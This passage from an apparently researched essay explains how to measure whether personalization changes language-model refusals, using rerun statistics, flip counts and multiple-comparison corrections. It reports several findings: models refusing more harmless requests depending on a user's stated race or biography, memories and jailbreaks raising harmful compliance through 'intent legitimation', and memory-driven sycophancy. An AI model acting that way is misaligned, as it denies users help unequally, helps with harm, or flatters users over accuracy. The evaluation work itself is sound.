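The last two rows have equally large changes and nearly the same flip rates, but the test almost always detects the change in the first of these rows and almost never the one in the second. The test also needs many cases, since with 100 instead of 300 it detected the uniform shift only 44% of the time.

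The simulation also shows why the rerun rate must come from both conditions. If an evaluator of the uniform shift had rerun only the first condition, they would have found a rate of 7.8%. Subtracting this from 12.2% would leave 4.4 points, suggesting a typical shift of 21 points, about twice the real one. This estimate is too high because the shift itself made the second condition noisier. Many cases started with a probability of 0 and never varied, but a case with a probability of 0.1 has a rerun flip rate of 18%. The average rerun rate over both conditions was 11.5%, which accounts for nearly all of the flips. The figures in the invented example are similar, so its estimate of 20 points would be badly wrong if the 8% had come from the baseline condition alone.

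### What repeated runs add

A flip seen only once can't be attributed to personalization, because a request that the model refuses half the time in both conditions will flip in half of all comparisons. In the first invented breakdown, such requests produce 80 of the 120 flips, and with one run per condition, those 80 can't be distinguished from the 40 that personalization caused. Sometimes the response contains evidence of the cause. In the hiking example, the model treated a harmful request as a question about campfires, which suggests that the stored memories caused the flip. A plain refusal or a plain answer usually contains no such evidence.

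To estimate how much personalization changed the refusal rate for one request, the evaluator has to run that request repeatedly with and without personalization. Suppose a model refuses it in 9 of 10 baseline runs and 3 of 10 personalized runs. If the refusal probability were the same in both conditions, a gap this large would occur only about 2% of the time. That is decent evidence of a change if the request was chosen in advance. But in a search through 1,000 requests, a few gaps of this size could occur by chance, so the evaluator should confirm them with new runs.

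Estimating the average squared change takes much less work, because errors on individual requests partly average out over a large test set. Two runs per request in each condition are enough to measure both rerun rates. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), which tests models for gender bias in emergency triage, ran a check of this kind by sending the same 500 cases to Gemini 3 Flash twice at temperature 0. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend mixing the conditions in random order. Otherwise, a model update partway through the test could look like an effect of the user's information.

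Repeated runs also make it easier to detect a net change. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides noise into the part that comes from rerunning the same questions and the part that comes from which questions were chosen. Averaging over many runs removes only the first part, but in comparisons between models that part was usually larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing only the overall scores of two models with one run each requires a difference of about 11 percentage points for statistical significance. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang studied correct answers, so the gains for refusals could be different.

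How evaluators combine the runs also matters. Weidener and colleagues sent each protein-design request to each model five times, then used McNemar's test to compare versions of Claude Opus on the most common outcome for each request. Majority voting reduces noise but doesn't remove it. In the clinical study, voting over five runs cut the main model's rerun flip rate by 39%. But voting can also hide large changes and exaggerate small ones. If a request's refusal probability falls from 0.95 to 0.65, the majority will usually still be a refusal, though the model now answers seven times as often. A fall from 0.55 to 0.45 is much smaller but more likely to change the majority. Comparing the share of refusals in each condition avoids this problem.

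Setting the temperature to 0 has a similar drawback. It removes most of the noise, but users of a chatbot that runs at a higher temperature will get responses that the test never sampled. Giving both conditions the same random draws can also reduce noise. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) found that this could cut the number of samples needed to compare models on benchmarks by up to 75%. But the squared-change formula would no longer apply, because it assumes that the runs in the two conditions are independent.

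Evaluators with a limited budget would miss many real changes if they repeated only the requests that flipped the first time. A request whose refusal probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6 has a 58% chance of showing the same outcome in both conditions when each is run once. Repeating only borderline requests would also miss real changes, judging by a study of user pushback rather than personalization. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested how eleven models respond when a user objects to an answer, and compared each result with reruns that left out the objection. The effects were several times larger when the model had been close to undecided, but items on which it had been certain still contributed about half of the total effect in the most affected cases.

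## Do refusals of the same request change with the user, and in which direction?

Refusals do change with the user, and the direction depends on both the request and the user. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* gave an early example with political requests. It introduced simulated users to GPT-3.5, which then ran the free version of ChatGPT, and asked the model to argue for political positions. GPT-3.5 tended to refuse requests that clashed with the user's politics.

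| Refusal rate by request | Conservative user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative position | 44% | 76% |
| Liberal position | 68% | 40% |
| Simple average of the two | 56% | 58% |

The gaps of 32 and 28 points nearly cancel, so a test with equal numbers of conservative and liberal requests would have found a difference of only 2 points between the users. The gaps would probably be smaller for a random selection of political requests, because the researchers kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for some but not all of 22 sample users.

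*Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models* (Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2024) tested a range of models with descriptions of 31 kinds of user. GPT-3.5 answered fewer unsafe prompts when given any user identity than when given none. Other models changed by different amounts and sometimes answered more. Across models, describing the user as a minor typically led to fewer unsafe answers, and describing the user as non-binary tended to lead to more. The study scores each model by how widely its average results vary between users, so if a model refuses two users different requests but their averages are equal, the difference does not affect the score.

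Vijjini and colleagues also found that when the prompt said only "My identity is" followed by a description, the model claimed the user's identity as its own in 92.3% of checks. This fell to zero when the prompt told the model that it was a helpful assistant before describing the user. An experiment with a carelessly worded profile can therefore measure role-playing instead of personalization.

### Six ways of signalling identity

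*Dialect vs Demographics* has more detailed results for a single model. The researchers took 2,219 sentence openings about gender, race, religion and politics from Wikipedia, and asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B to respond to each in one short sentence. The baseline instruction contained nothing about the user. Three other versions introduced the user as a Black, White or Singaporean male sales executive. The last two had no biography but used a dialect, African American Vernacular English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

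Qwen never refused, so the refusal results come from Gemma alone. They cover 2,201 prompts in each condition.

| What the instruction contained | Refusals | Refusal rate | Explicit refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user (baseline) | 100 | 4.5% | 5 |
| Stated White identity | 455 | 20.7% | 15 |
| Stated Black identity | 637 | 28.9% | 7 |
| Stated Singaporean identity | 414 | 18.8% | 6 |
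| African American dialect | 119 | 5.4% | 3 |
| Singlish | 18 | 0.8% | 2 |

After adjusting for differences between prompts, the researchers estimate that changing the stated identity from White to Black, a one-word change to the introduction, raised the chance of refusal by 7.5 percentage points. Changing it from White to Singaporean lowered the chance by 1.8 points.

Both effects are relative to a user who says he is White. Relative to the baseline condition, all three introductions raised the refusal rate, by 14 to 24 points. Some of that rise may have nothing to do with race, since the introductions also included the user's gender, his job and a statement that he needed help. The request for help alone is an unlikely cause, because the dialect instructions also included it and led to few refusals. But the study didn't test an introduction that left out race, so we can't tell how much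 such an introduction would have raised the rate.

Most of these refusals also had little to do with danger. Of the 1,743 refusals, only 38 were explicit. The other 1,705 were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt or finish the thought, which is an understandable response to a fragment like "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion".

The researchers give two reasons for counting the evasions. They argue that every profile came with the same fragments, so if the fragments had really needed clarification, Gemma would have asked for it about equally often across users. They also argue that a user who has to explain himself again has not received the help he asked for. Together, these points make a good case that Gemma served these users unequally, but they are weaker support for the researchers' view that the word "Black" sets off safety filters. An introduction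 may instead make the message more like a conversation, where a question is a natural reply. The White user got the most explicit refusals, but the difference, 15 against 7, is too small to support a conclusion.

Gemma refused far less often when the user's dialect suggested an identity than when the user stated one, which the researchers call a "dialect jailbreak". Compared with the baseline, though, the African American dialect slightly raised the refusal rate, while Singlish lowered it. The requests were harmless, so fewer refusals made Gemma more useful, and the study does not show whether writing in a dialect would also get a user help with a dangerous request. The dialect instructions were also synthetic, and native speakers might write quite differently.

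### How much can 706 mixed prompts show?

The researchers found 706 prompts that Gemma refused in some conditions and answered in others. They see this as evidence that the stated identity caused the refusals, since the prompt hadn't changed. But they report no reruns and no temperature setting, and Gemma could also refuse a prompt in one condition and answer it in another by chance.

Six conditions give chance several opportunities. Suppose Gemma refuses a prompt with probability p whoever is asking. The prompt will come out the same way every time only if Gemma refuses it six times or answers it six times, so:

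chance of a mixed prompt = 1 − p⁶ − (1 − p)⁶

If Gemma refuses a prompt with probability 0.1, the prompt has a 47% chance of ending up in the mixed group. With probability 0.3, the chance is 88%. Almost any prompt that Gemma sometimes refuses would therefore probably end up in this group, even if the user made no difference.

The count of 706 is close to the number of prompts that Gemma refused at least once. Gemma refused only 18 prompts in the Singlish condition, so it refused at most 18 in all six conditions. Every other prompt it refused at least once counts as mixed.

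However, chance can't explain the totals. If the conditions had made no difference, each would have had about 290 refusals, but the actual counts run from 18 to 637. Something about the instructions clearly affected refusals, though we can't say on which of the 706 prompts.

The totals also limit how many prompts can have flipped between two profiles, meaning that Gemma refused them for one user and answered them for the other. Gemma refused at most about 724 different prompts (706 plus 18), and it refused 637 for the stated Black user. Allowing for a few duplicates in the test set, it therefore refused at most about 100 prompts for the White user that it answered for the Black user. The two users' totals differ by 182, so the number of prompts refused for the Black user but answered for the White user must be 182 higher. Roughly three-quarters or more of the flips between these two profiles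 were therefore prompts that Gemma refused for the Black user and answered for the White user.

We can infer much less this way about the White and Singaporean users. Their totals differ by only 41, but anywhere from 41 to about 600 prompts could have flipped between them.

### A biography and a health disclosure

*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (March 2026) comes closer to a safety test, because half of its requests are meant to be refused. It uses AgentHarm, a set of 176 harmful tasks in which a model must use tools over several steps, and a harmless counterpart of each task. It tests eight models in three conditions: no user biography, a biography mentioning an office job and ordinary hobbies, and the same biography plus a sentence disclosing a mental health condition.

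Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of the harmless tasks without a biography, 38.1% with the plain one and 46.0% with the disclosure. Its refusals of harmful tasks rose only from 94.3% without a biography to 95.5% with the disclosure. This was a net increase of 32 refusals of harmless tasks and 2 of harmful ones. Opus had little room to improve on the harmful tasks because it already refused all but 10 of them without a biography. A single refusal rate for both kinds of task would have risen by almost 10 points and made the model look considerably more cautious, although it had mainly become less useful.

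More than half of the rise in refusals of harmless tasks came with the plain biography, before any mention of health. Adding the mental health disclosure raised refusals by another 8 points, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing several models. In a smaller experiment with three models, disclosing a mental health condition, a chronic illness or a physical disability did not reliably change refusals compared with the plain biography. So the evidence that models react to *some* information about the user is stronger than the evidence that they react to mental health in particular.

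DeepSeek 3.2 changed in a more desirable way. Its refusals of harmful tasks rose from 47.7% without a biography to 61.9% with the disclosure, while it still refused almost no harmless ones. The rise is much too large to be due to chance.

More refusals didn't always mean less progress on harmful tasks, though. The study also ran the harmful tasks with a jailbreak, a prompt meant to override a model's safety training. Under the jailbreak, the disclosure raised Gemini 3 Pro's refusal rate from 44.9% to 53.4%, but the model's average score for carrying out the tasks also rose, from 22.8% to 27.7%.

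### Recovering the flips from the p-values

The study compares the same tasks across conditions but reports its main results as averages. GPT-5 mini refused 78 harmful tasks (44.3%) without a biography and 83 (47.2%) with the disclosure, a net increase of 5. By the bounds on the flip rate, anywhere from 5 to 161 tasks could have flipped.

An appendix gives p-values from the exact version of McNemar's test, which uses only the number of tasks that flipped in each direction. Those two counts can therefore be worked out from the p-value and the net change. For GPT-5 mini, the p-value is 0.597, so the counts must be 31 newly refused tasks and 26 newly answered ones. Nearly a third of the outcomes changed, while the refusal rate moved by less than three percentage points.

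The last two columns of this table come from the same calculation. All the results compare harmful tasks without a biography to harmful tasks with the disclosure.

| Model | Refusal rates | Flips the rates allow | Newly refused | Newly answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.3% → 95.5% | 2 to 18 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.6% → 92.0% | 6 to 34 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.9% → 59.1% | 18 to 162 | 38 | 20 |
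| GPT-5 mini | 44.3% → 47.2% | 5 to 161 | 31 | 26 |

GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 had almost the same number of flips, but their net changes were 5 and 18 tasks.

The disclosure probably didn't cause most of the 26 changes in which GPT-5 mini newly answered a harmful task. The same calculation gives 58 flips between no biography and the plain one, and 57 between the plain biography and the one with the disclosure. Adding one sentence to a biography changed about as many outcomes as adding the whole biography. Reruns of a very inconsistent model would produce this pattern, since any two runs would differ about equally often. Agent tasks may vary especially often between runs, because a refusal at any step counts and each step is another chance for the runs to diverge. The study reports no reruns, so the rerun flip rate is unknown.

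GPT-5 mini flipped on 57 or 58 tasks between any two conditions, but it had mixed results on 86 tasks across all three. That is almost half of the set, even though its refusal rate stayed between 44% and 50%. The 86 is half the total of 172 flips (57, 58 and 57), because a task with mixed results across three conditions differs in exactly two of the three pairings. Six conditions, as in the dialect study, would probably have produced more tasks with mixed results.

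### Personas in long conversations

Assigning a role to a model can make it handle both harmful and harmless requests worse. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) told seven models to play fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, and gave them the harmful and harmless requests in XSTest. At the start of a conversation, models with a persona answered more of the harmful requests and refused more of the harmless ones than the same models without a persona.

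A refusal rate pooled over safe and unsafe requests can stay the same even when a persona changes which requests a model refuses. For example, suppose a persona led a model to answer 20 more of XSTest's 200 unsafe requests and refuse 20 more of its 250 safe ones. The model's refusal rate over all 450 requests would not change.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues inserted the requests at ten points in conversations of more than 100 exchanges. As the conversations went on, the models gradually stopped acting in character and went back to refusing harmful requests about as often as they did without a persona. In interview-style conversations about the character, they also refused more and more harmless requests. Gemma 3 27B, playing a witch, at first answered a question about staging a massacre for a television show, but refused it after 102 exchanges. If the model in the invented example went back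 to refusing the 20 unsafe requests but kept refusing the 20 safe ones, its pooled rate would rise by 4.4 points. The rise would come entirely from the restored refusals of unsafe requests, and the over-refusal of safe ones would have been hidden in the pooled rate from the beginning.

Some of the responses counted as answers to harmful requests were not dangerous. The automatic judge counted only explicit refusals as refusals, and was instructed to treat jokes, digressions and criticism in a character's voice as answers. For example, when asked how to snipe a local politician, Gemma 3 4B, playing the hapless manager Michael Scott, talked about exposing the politician's lack of connection with the people. That counts as an answer, even though it gave no help with shooting anyone.

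Although these personas are roles for the model and not descriptions of users, the results suggest that an instruction's effect can fade or change over a conversation. A test that describes the user and immediately sends one request might miss similar changes under personalization.

### Have researchers overestimated persona effects?

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) conclude in *No for Some, Yes for Others* that earlier work may have overestimated how much personas affect refusals. They tested 15 personas on 16 open models, using nine wordings of the prompt and three harmless tasks (judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness and rating offensiveness). The choice of model had the largest influence on refusals, followed by the task, the persona and the wording.

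Some persona effects were still large. When rating offensiveness, Qwen1.5-32B never refused without a persona but refused 17.3% of the time with one. Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate rose by 13 percentage points. Personas described as Black drew the most refusals, averaging 14.7% across models on the two sensitive tasks, compared with 4.2% for able-bodied personas. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused much less than older ones, but Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma models.

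The model mattered most, which isn't surprising. On the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time, while six of the 16 models refused less than 0.5% of the time, so their refusals could barely vary with the persona. The statistical analysis also averages over models. It measures how much the overall refusal rate changes when the persona is known, so a persona that raised refusals in one model and lowered them in another could appear to have no effect. A second analysis has the same limitation because it estimates a single effect for each persona across all 16 models.

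The persona prompts also differ from ordinary personalization. They asked how, for example, a Black person would classify a text, while the prompts without a persona asked for the classification directly. A model might reasonably refuse to speak for a whole group but still help one of its members, so the results are weak evidence about users in either direction.

The studies of real user information agree with Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues that the choice of model matters. In the dialect study, Qwen3-VL-8B refused no requests from any user. In the agent study, refusals of harmful tasks without a biography ranged from 35.2% to 94.3% across models, while the largest rise with the disclosure was 14.2 points. An evaluator who tests only one model could easily find a large effect of the user or none, depending on the model. But people usually use one chatbot model at a time, and large differences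 between models don't make any one of them treat its users more equally.

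## Does personalization affect some kinds of harm more than others?

In PS-Bench, the benchmark that Guo and colleagues built to study cases like the hiking example, models with stored memories gave more harmful answers overall. The increase was much larger for some kinds of harm than for others, and sometimes the rate fell.

The users in PS-Bench are ten fictional people whose chat histories cover ordinary matters such as hobbies, work and plans. Five memory systems (LDAgent, A-Mem, Mem0, MemOS and MemU) stored these histories in different ways. For example, Mem0 keeps fairly abstract facts, while A-Mem writes detailed notes with keywords and tags. For each request, the system retrieved three memories and added them to the prompt. Guo and colleagues combined each system with each of five models and compared each of the 25 pairings with the same model without memories.

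The 750 harmful requests fall into eight harm categories, with 50 requests in the privacy category and 100 in each of the others. The results are attack success rates, not refusal rates. The automatic judge agreed with human annotators on 96.3% of a sample of 160 responses.

This table gives the rates without and with memory. The averages over all 25 pairings are calculated from the published figures.

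| Harm category | Average of 25 pairings | DeepSeek-V3.2 with A-Mem | GPT-4o-mini with LDAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 24.2% → 35.5% | 23.0% → 35.9% | 36.0% → 44.2% |
| Self-harm | 5.6% → 17.3% | 1.0% → 39.8% | 16.0% → 20.3% |
| Medical | 5.6% → 14.5% | 2.0% → 17.4% | 11.0% → 17.9% |
| Financial | 5.4% → 18.4% | 4.0% → 22.2% | 6.0% → 16.9% |
| Abuse | 22.0% → 33.1% | 7.0% → 33.9% | 52.0% → 48.5% |
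| Unethical behavior | 9.0% → 23.3% | 2.0% → 28.0% | 22.0% → 27.6% |
| Sexual | 22.2% → 38.8% | 11.0% → 36.1% | 34.0% → 42.2% |
| Privacy | 13.2% → 16.7% | 22.0% → 15.6% | 8.0% → 6.8% |
| **Mean of the eight** | **13.4% → 24.7%** | **9.0% → 28.6%** | **23.1% → 28.1%** |

The mean rose in all 25 pairings. It usually rose least with Mem0, which had the lowest mean of the five systems for every model except GPT-4o.

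But individual categories can differ widely from the mean. For DeepSeek-V3.2 with A-Mem, the mean rose by about 20 points, while self-harm rose by 39 and privacy fell by 6. For GPT-4o-mini with LDAgent, the mean rose by 5 points, while abuse and privacy both fell. Of the 200 results across 25 pairings and eight categories, 185 are rises and 15 are falls. Eleven of the falls are in privacy, and the other four are in abuse, all with GPT-4o-mini.

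The five models also differed widely. With memory, the self-harm rate rose by an average of 28.6 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 3.1 for GPT-4o-mini.

### Which category changed most?

The answer depends on whether we measure the change in percentage points or as a ratio. Averaged over 25 pairings, sexual content rose most in points, by 16.6. Financial harm rose by 13.0 points but more than tripled, because it started at 5.4%. Privacy changed least on both measures.

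Guo and colleagues emphasize relative increases in their main result, that personalization raised attack success rates by between 15.8% and 243.7%. Relative increases look largest where the baseline is low. The relative increase was 157.6% for Qwen3-8B with A-Mem and 96.9% for GPT-4o with LDAgent, but the rise in percentage points was slightly larger for GPT-4o (14.1 against 13.6). We need the rise in percentage points to estimate how many more harmful answers people would get.

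Ratios are also unstable when the baseline is close to zero. DeepSeek-V3.2's self-harm rate of 1.0% without memory probably comes from a single harmful answer to 100 requests. The baseline rates are all whole numbers, and all even numbers for privacy, as they would be if each request were run once. One more harmful answer without memory would have made the increase twentyfold instead of fortyfold, but would hardly have changed the rise in percentage points.

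The small falls are less certain than the large rises because run-to-run variation could easily produce them. GPT-4o-mini's abuse rate with LDAgent fell by three or four requests out of 100, and DeepSeek-V3.2's privacy rate fell by about three out of 50. Four memory systems lowered GPT-4o-mini's abuse rate, but these results aren't independent because they share one baseline. If that baseline was a little high by chance, every comparison would lean toward a fall.

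### Why privacy is different

A fall in the privacy category also doesn't mean the model became better at protecting private information. Most requests in the benchmark test whether a model will help with something harmful, but the privacy requests ask for personal details, such as the address the model has on record. In the main experiment, the chat histories contained no such details, so the model had nothing real to leak.

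Guo and colleagues therefore reran the privacy requests after adding invented names, addresses and phone numbers to the histories. The attack success rate rose from 7.4% to 26.8% for GPT-4o with A-Mem, and from 18.6% to 43.8% for Qwen3-235B with A-Mem. The rate rose in five of the six pairings they report. DeepSeek-V3.2 isn't among them, so we don't know whether its apparent improvement would have persisted with the added details.

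Qwen3-8B had high rates of privacy harm even when it had no personal details to reveal. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the model making details up. The privacy category therefore covers at least two problems, leaking real information and inventing false information, and the mix varies by model.

### What a category average still hides

Splitting the results by category doesn't remove cancellation, since requests within a category can change in opposite directions. GPT-4o-mini's abuse rate with LDAgent is close to the worst case. By the bounds derived earlier, which hold for any yes-or-no outcome, rates of 52.0% and 48.5% mean that anywhere from 3.5% to 99.5% of outcomes could have changed.

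The categories are also broad. The abuse category includes requests about both animals and children, so a rise in one could offset a fall in the other. The paper's examples vary a lot in how dangerous they are. One abuse item is an opinion about eating pets that have died, which doesn't ask for help. The sexual category includes the question "Should I sell sex?" alongside requests involving harassment. A 10-point rise in such a category could come from alarming answers or fairly harmless ones.

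### When a memory makes a request look legitimate

Guo and colleagues attribute the rises to what they call intent legitimation. A model has to infer why someone is asking, and a true, harmless memory can suggest an innocent reason, as the hiking memories did. Unlike a jailbreak, this requires no deception.

If this is right, a memory should matter most when it is relevant to the request. To test this, the researchers wrote extra, harmless conversations on five themes: irritability, depression, disease, financial trouble and loneliness. They added each theme to the histories of two users whose existing personalities fitted it. They report that harmful answers rose mainly in the categories that matched the theme, and stayed about the same or fell in the others. A history of money worries, for example, would mainly affect financial requests.

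For GPT-4o with LDAgent, the overall mean refusal rate rose only slightly, from 28.6% with the ordinary histories to 29.2% with the themed ones. The rise came entirely from privacy, where the figure is identical to the one from the experiment that added personal details. The mean of the other seven categories fell from 31.5% to 31.0%.

Memories on unrelated subjects can also make harmful answers more common. Averaged over the five themes, GPT-4o with LDAgent gave harmful answers to 44.9% of the hate speech requests, compared with 25.0% without memory. If only irritability, the closest match, had any effect, the other four themes would have stayed at 25%, and the average would have been 40% even if irritability had pushed its own rate to 100%. Other memories must have contributed, so a matching theme seems to add to a broader effect of having memories at all.

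*The Memory Trap* (2026) also found that agents that keep notes on harmless interactions can carry their effects from one subject to another. In one case, a user asked for kindness after failing an exam, and the agent turned this into a general rule about empathy and later endorsed an incorrect solution. Memories of users who wanted emotional support raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem from 21% to 55%. Memories of users hurt by uncritical feedback had the opposite effect, leading agents to find flaws in sound arguments. These are failures of judgment, not refusal, but they suggest that memories can change a model's general manner as well as give it a reason to comply with a particular request.

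Guo and colleagues offer three more pieces of evidence, none of them conclusive. The first is a set of 1,986 harmful requests written to fit the lives of particular users. If the problem is that requests appear legitimate, memory should raise the attack success rate more on these requests than on generic ones. It did for Qwen3-235B, whose attack success rate, averaged over three memory systems, rose by 14.1 points on the tailored requests and 10.6 on the generic ones. But for GPT-4o-mini the rate rose by 5.3 and 5.7 points, so tailoring made no clear difference.

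The researchers also examined the internal activity of Qwen3-8B. Without memories, its representations of harmful requests were close to those of other harmful requests. Adding memories moved them toward those of harmless requests. This shift would be expected if the model treated the requests as more legitimate, but it might also happen simply because the prompt now contained several lines of harmless text.

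In one countermeasure, the agent first picks out memories that might make the request seem justified, then adds a reminder not to use them that way. With GPT-4o-mini and MemOS, this lowered the mean attack success rate from 28.7% to 19.6%. The rate without any memory was 23.1%, so the reminder did more than undo the effect of the memories. For abuse, the rate was 37.8% with the reminder and 52.0% without memory, even though MemOS hadn't raised it. The reminder apparently made the model more cautious in general, which is useful but does little to explain why memories had made it more vulnerable. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's inferred view of the user's intent predicts whether it refuses, which gives some independent support to the idea behind the countermeasure.

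The number of memories retrieved also affects some kinds of harm but not others. When GPT-4o-mini with LDAgent retrieved one memory, its self-harm rate was 15.5%, about the same as without memory. With ten memories, it was 27.4%. The abuse rate stayed between 47% and 49% throughout.

Personal information doesn't always make harmful answers more likely, though. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, the plain biography lowered DeepSeek 3.2's average score for carrying out harmful tasks from 38.9% to 32.1%. The legitimacy explanation could account for the difference between the two studies. A memory system searches for the information most relevant to the request, while a fixed biography about an office job and watching movies gives no reason to help with a crime. But one study used chat requests and the other used multi-step tasks with tools, and they scored harm differently,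 so we can't be confident that the kind of personal information caused the different results.

### The average as a weighted sum

The earlier rule for a single group of requests, its change times its share of the test, extends to several categories that change at once. Suppose a test has N requests, of which nₖ belong to category k. The overall net change in refusals is the sum over categories of (newly refused − newly answered) ÷ N. Multiplying and dividing each term by nₖ gives:

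overall net change = sum over categories of (nₖ ÷ N) × (newly refused − newly answered in k) ÷ nₖ

The first factor is the category's share of the test, and the rest is the category's own net change. So:

**overall net change = sum of (category's share of the test × category's net change)**

Suppose the 1,000 requests in the example, of which 60 are newly answered and 60 newly refused, fall into four categories of 250. The last two columns show how much each category contributes to the overall change under two different mixes of requests. All the figures are invented.

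| Invented example | Newly answered | Newly refused | Net change in category | Contribution at 25% each | Contribution at 50, 25, 12.5 and 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 35 | 5 | −12.0 points | −3.0 | −6.0 |
| Fraud | 15 | 10 | −2.0 points | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Privacy | 4 | 30 | +10.4 points | +2.6 | +1.3 |
| Hate | 6 | 15 | +3.6 points | +0.9 | +0.45 |
| **All requests** | **60** | **60** | | **0** | **−4.75** |

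If requests are split equally among self-harm, fraud, privacy and hate, personalization doesn't change the overall refusal rate. If half of the requests concerned self-harm, a quarter fraud and an eighth each privacy and hate, the rate would fall by 4.75 points, even though the model behaves the same way within each category in both cases. By choosing other mixes, an evaluator could get any result from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 10.4.

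An unchanged refusal rate therefore depends partly on the mix of requests in the test set. The zero in this example depends on the test having as many privacy requests as self-harm requests. Real users would almost certainly send them in other proportions. An evaluator who knows those proportions can reweight the category results without rerunning the test, as long as the test requests in each category resemble the ones users send. The reweighted average still counts every request equally, however severe the harm.

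PS-Bench weights its eight categories equally, although privacy has half as many requests as each of the others. Weighting every request equally would change the means for DeepSeek-V3.2 with A-Mem from 9.0% to 8.1% and from 28.6% to 29.5%. The weighting makes little difference here because nearly all the categories moved in the same direction.

The type of harm can matter much more in other tests, even without personalization. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which tests assistants that handle sound and images as well as text, compares rates of unsafe responses across six types of harm. Gemini 3 Flash's rate for physical harm was 28.2 points below its overall rate, while its rate for psychological harm was 17.2 points above. This model would therefore look far safer in a test made up mostly of requests about physical harm than in one made up mostly of requests about psychological harm.

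### Could the category differences be chance?

If you divide results into enough categories, one will eventually seem to have changed by chance. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, work through a case with eight groups, the same number as in PS-Bench. If nothing has changed and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, eight independent tests have a 34% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95⁸). With 200 tests, we should expect about ten false alarms.

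By chance, a category of harmful requests could look unaffected by personalization even when it isn't. A similar error appeared in the ISIS-2 trial, which gave aspirin or a placebo to more than 17,000 people with heart attacks. Aspirin clearly reduced deaths overall, but the investigators then divided the patients by star sign. *Current misconception 3* reports that aspirin seemed useless for patients born under Libra or Gemini, with 150 deaths on aspirin and 147 on placebo, while it seemed to halve the death rate for Capricorns.

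One safeguard is to name the categories before seeing any results. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials, says analyses planned in advance are much more reliable than those suggested by the data, and asks researchers to report how many groups they examined. An evaluator who expects memories about depression to affect self-harm requests can write that down beforehand. If the evaluator instead tries 40 ways of sorting the requests and publishes only the most striking one, readers can't judge how strong the evidence is.

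Evaluators can also demand stronger evidence when they run more tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The invented example has four tests, so each p-value has to fall below 1.25%, which means the McNemar's test statistic has to exceed 6.24 instead of 3.84.

| Invented example | McNemar result | Passes alone (3.84) | Passes after correction (6.24) |
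|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 22.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Fraud | 1.0 | No | No |
| Privacy | 19.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Hate | 3.86 | Yes | No |

The changes in self-harm and privacy are far too large to dismiss as chance, but the change in hate passed only narrowly and might well be chance. Two less strict methods lead to the same conclusions. Holm's procedure relaxes the threshold after each comparison that passes, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies either method across all the comparisons, not just those someone might choose to report.

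Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real changes easier to miss. In Gelman and colleagues' example of a program for premature babies at eight sites, the effect was significant at seven sites before the Bonferroni correction and at five after it. In a safety test, the correction could hide a category in which the model has started to give dangerous help. The corrected result for hate therefore shows that the evidence of a change is weak, but it doesn't show that nothing changed.

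Separate tests also don't directly show whether categories differ, because one category can reach significance and another miss it when the two changes are nearly the same size. CONSORT recommends testing the difference between groups. In the invented example, this means testing whether the split between newly answered and newly refused requests is the same in all four categories. A single standard chi-squared test gives 47.2, where anything above 7.8 would be significant, so the categories clearly differ.

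Gelman and colleagues prefer estimating all the groups together to applying corrections. Their method, partial pooling, pulls each group's estimate toward the overall mean, most strongly for the groups with the least data. An extreme result therefore moves a long way if it comes from 20 requests but hardly at all if it comes from 2,000. Estimates also move less when the groups seem to really differ. In the invented example, they differ so much that the estimate for hate would only shrink from +3.6 to about +3.5 points. If the categories were small and similar, their estimates would end up close together.

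Pooling assumes that the categories are related, which is usually reasonable for requests to the same model. But it could understate a real change in one small, unusual category. If memories affected only self-harm requests, and the test had just 20 of them, the other categories would pull the self-harm estimate toward zero. Evaluators should therefore publish the raw counts as well.

The most convincing check is to test the finding on new requests. *Research methods for subgrouping low back pain*, which addresses the same problem in medicine, recommends replication in an independent sample and describes reanalyzing the original data as an inadequate substitute. In the invented example, the evaluator would collect new self-harm and privacy requests, predict the direction of each change, and run both conditions again. Rerunning the old requests would show whether the changes were due to run-to-run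 variation, but not whether they were peculiar to those 500 requests. The new changes will often be somewhat smaller, because a category that stands out in a search usually does so partly by chance.

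## When do a few newly answered requests matter more than the average?

Suppose personalization makes a model refuse one more request for an insulting joke and answer one more request for instructions to make a nerve agent. Its refusal rate stays the same because the rate counts every request equally, but risk depends on how bad the consequences would be as well as how often they occur.

Most safety tests don't measure this difference. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

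### Weighting flips by severity

An evaluator can give each request a severity weight, a number stating how bad it would be to answer it. Adding up these weights, instead of counting requests, gives a severity-weighted change:

severity-weighted change = total weight of newly refused requests − total weight of newly answered requests

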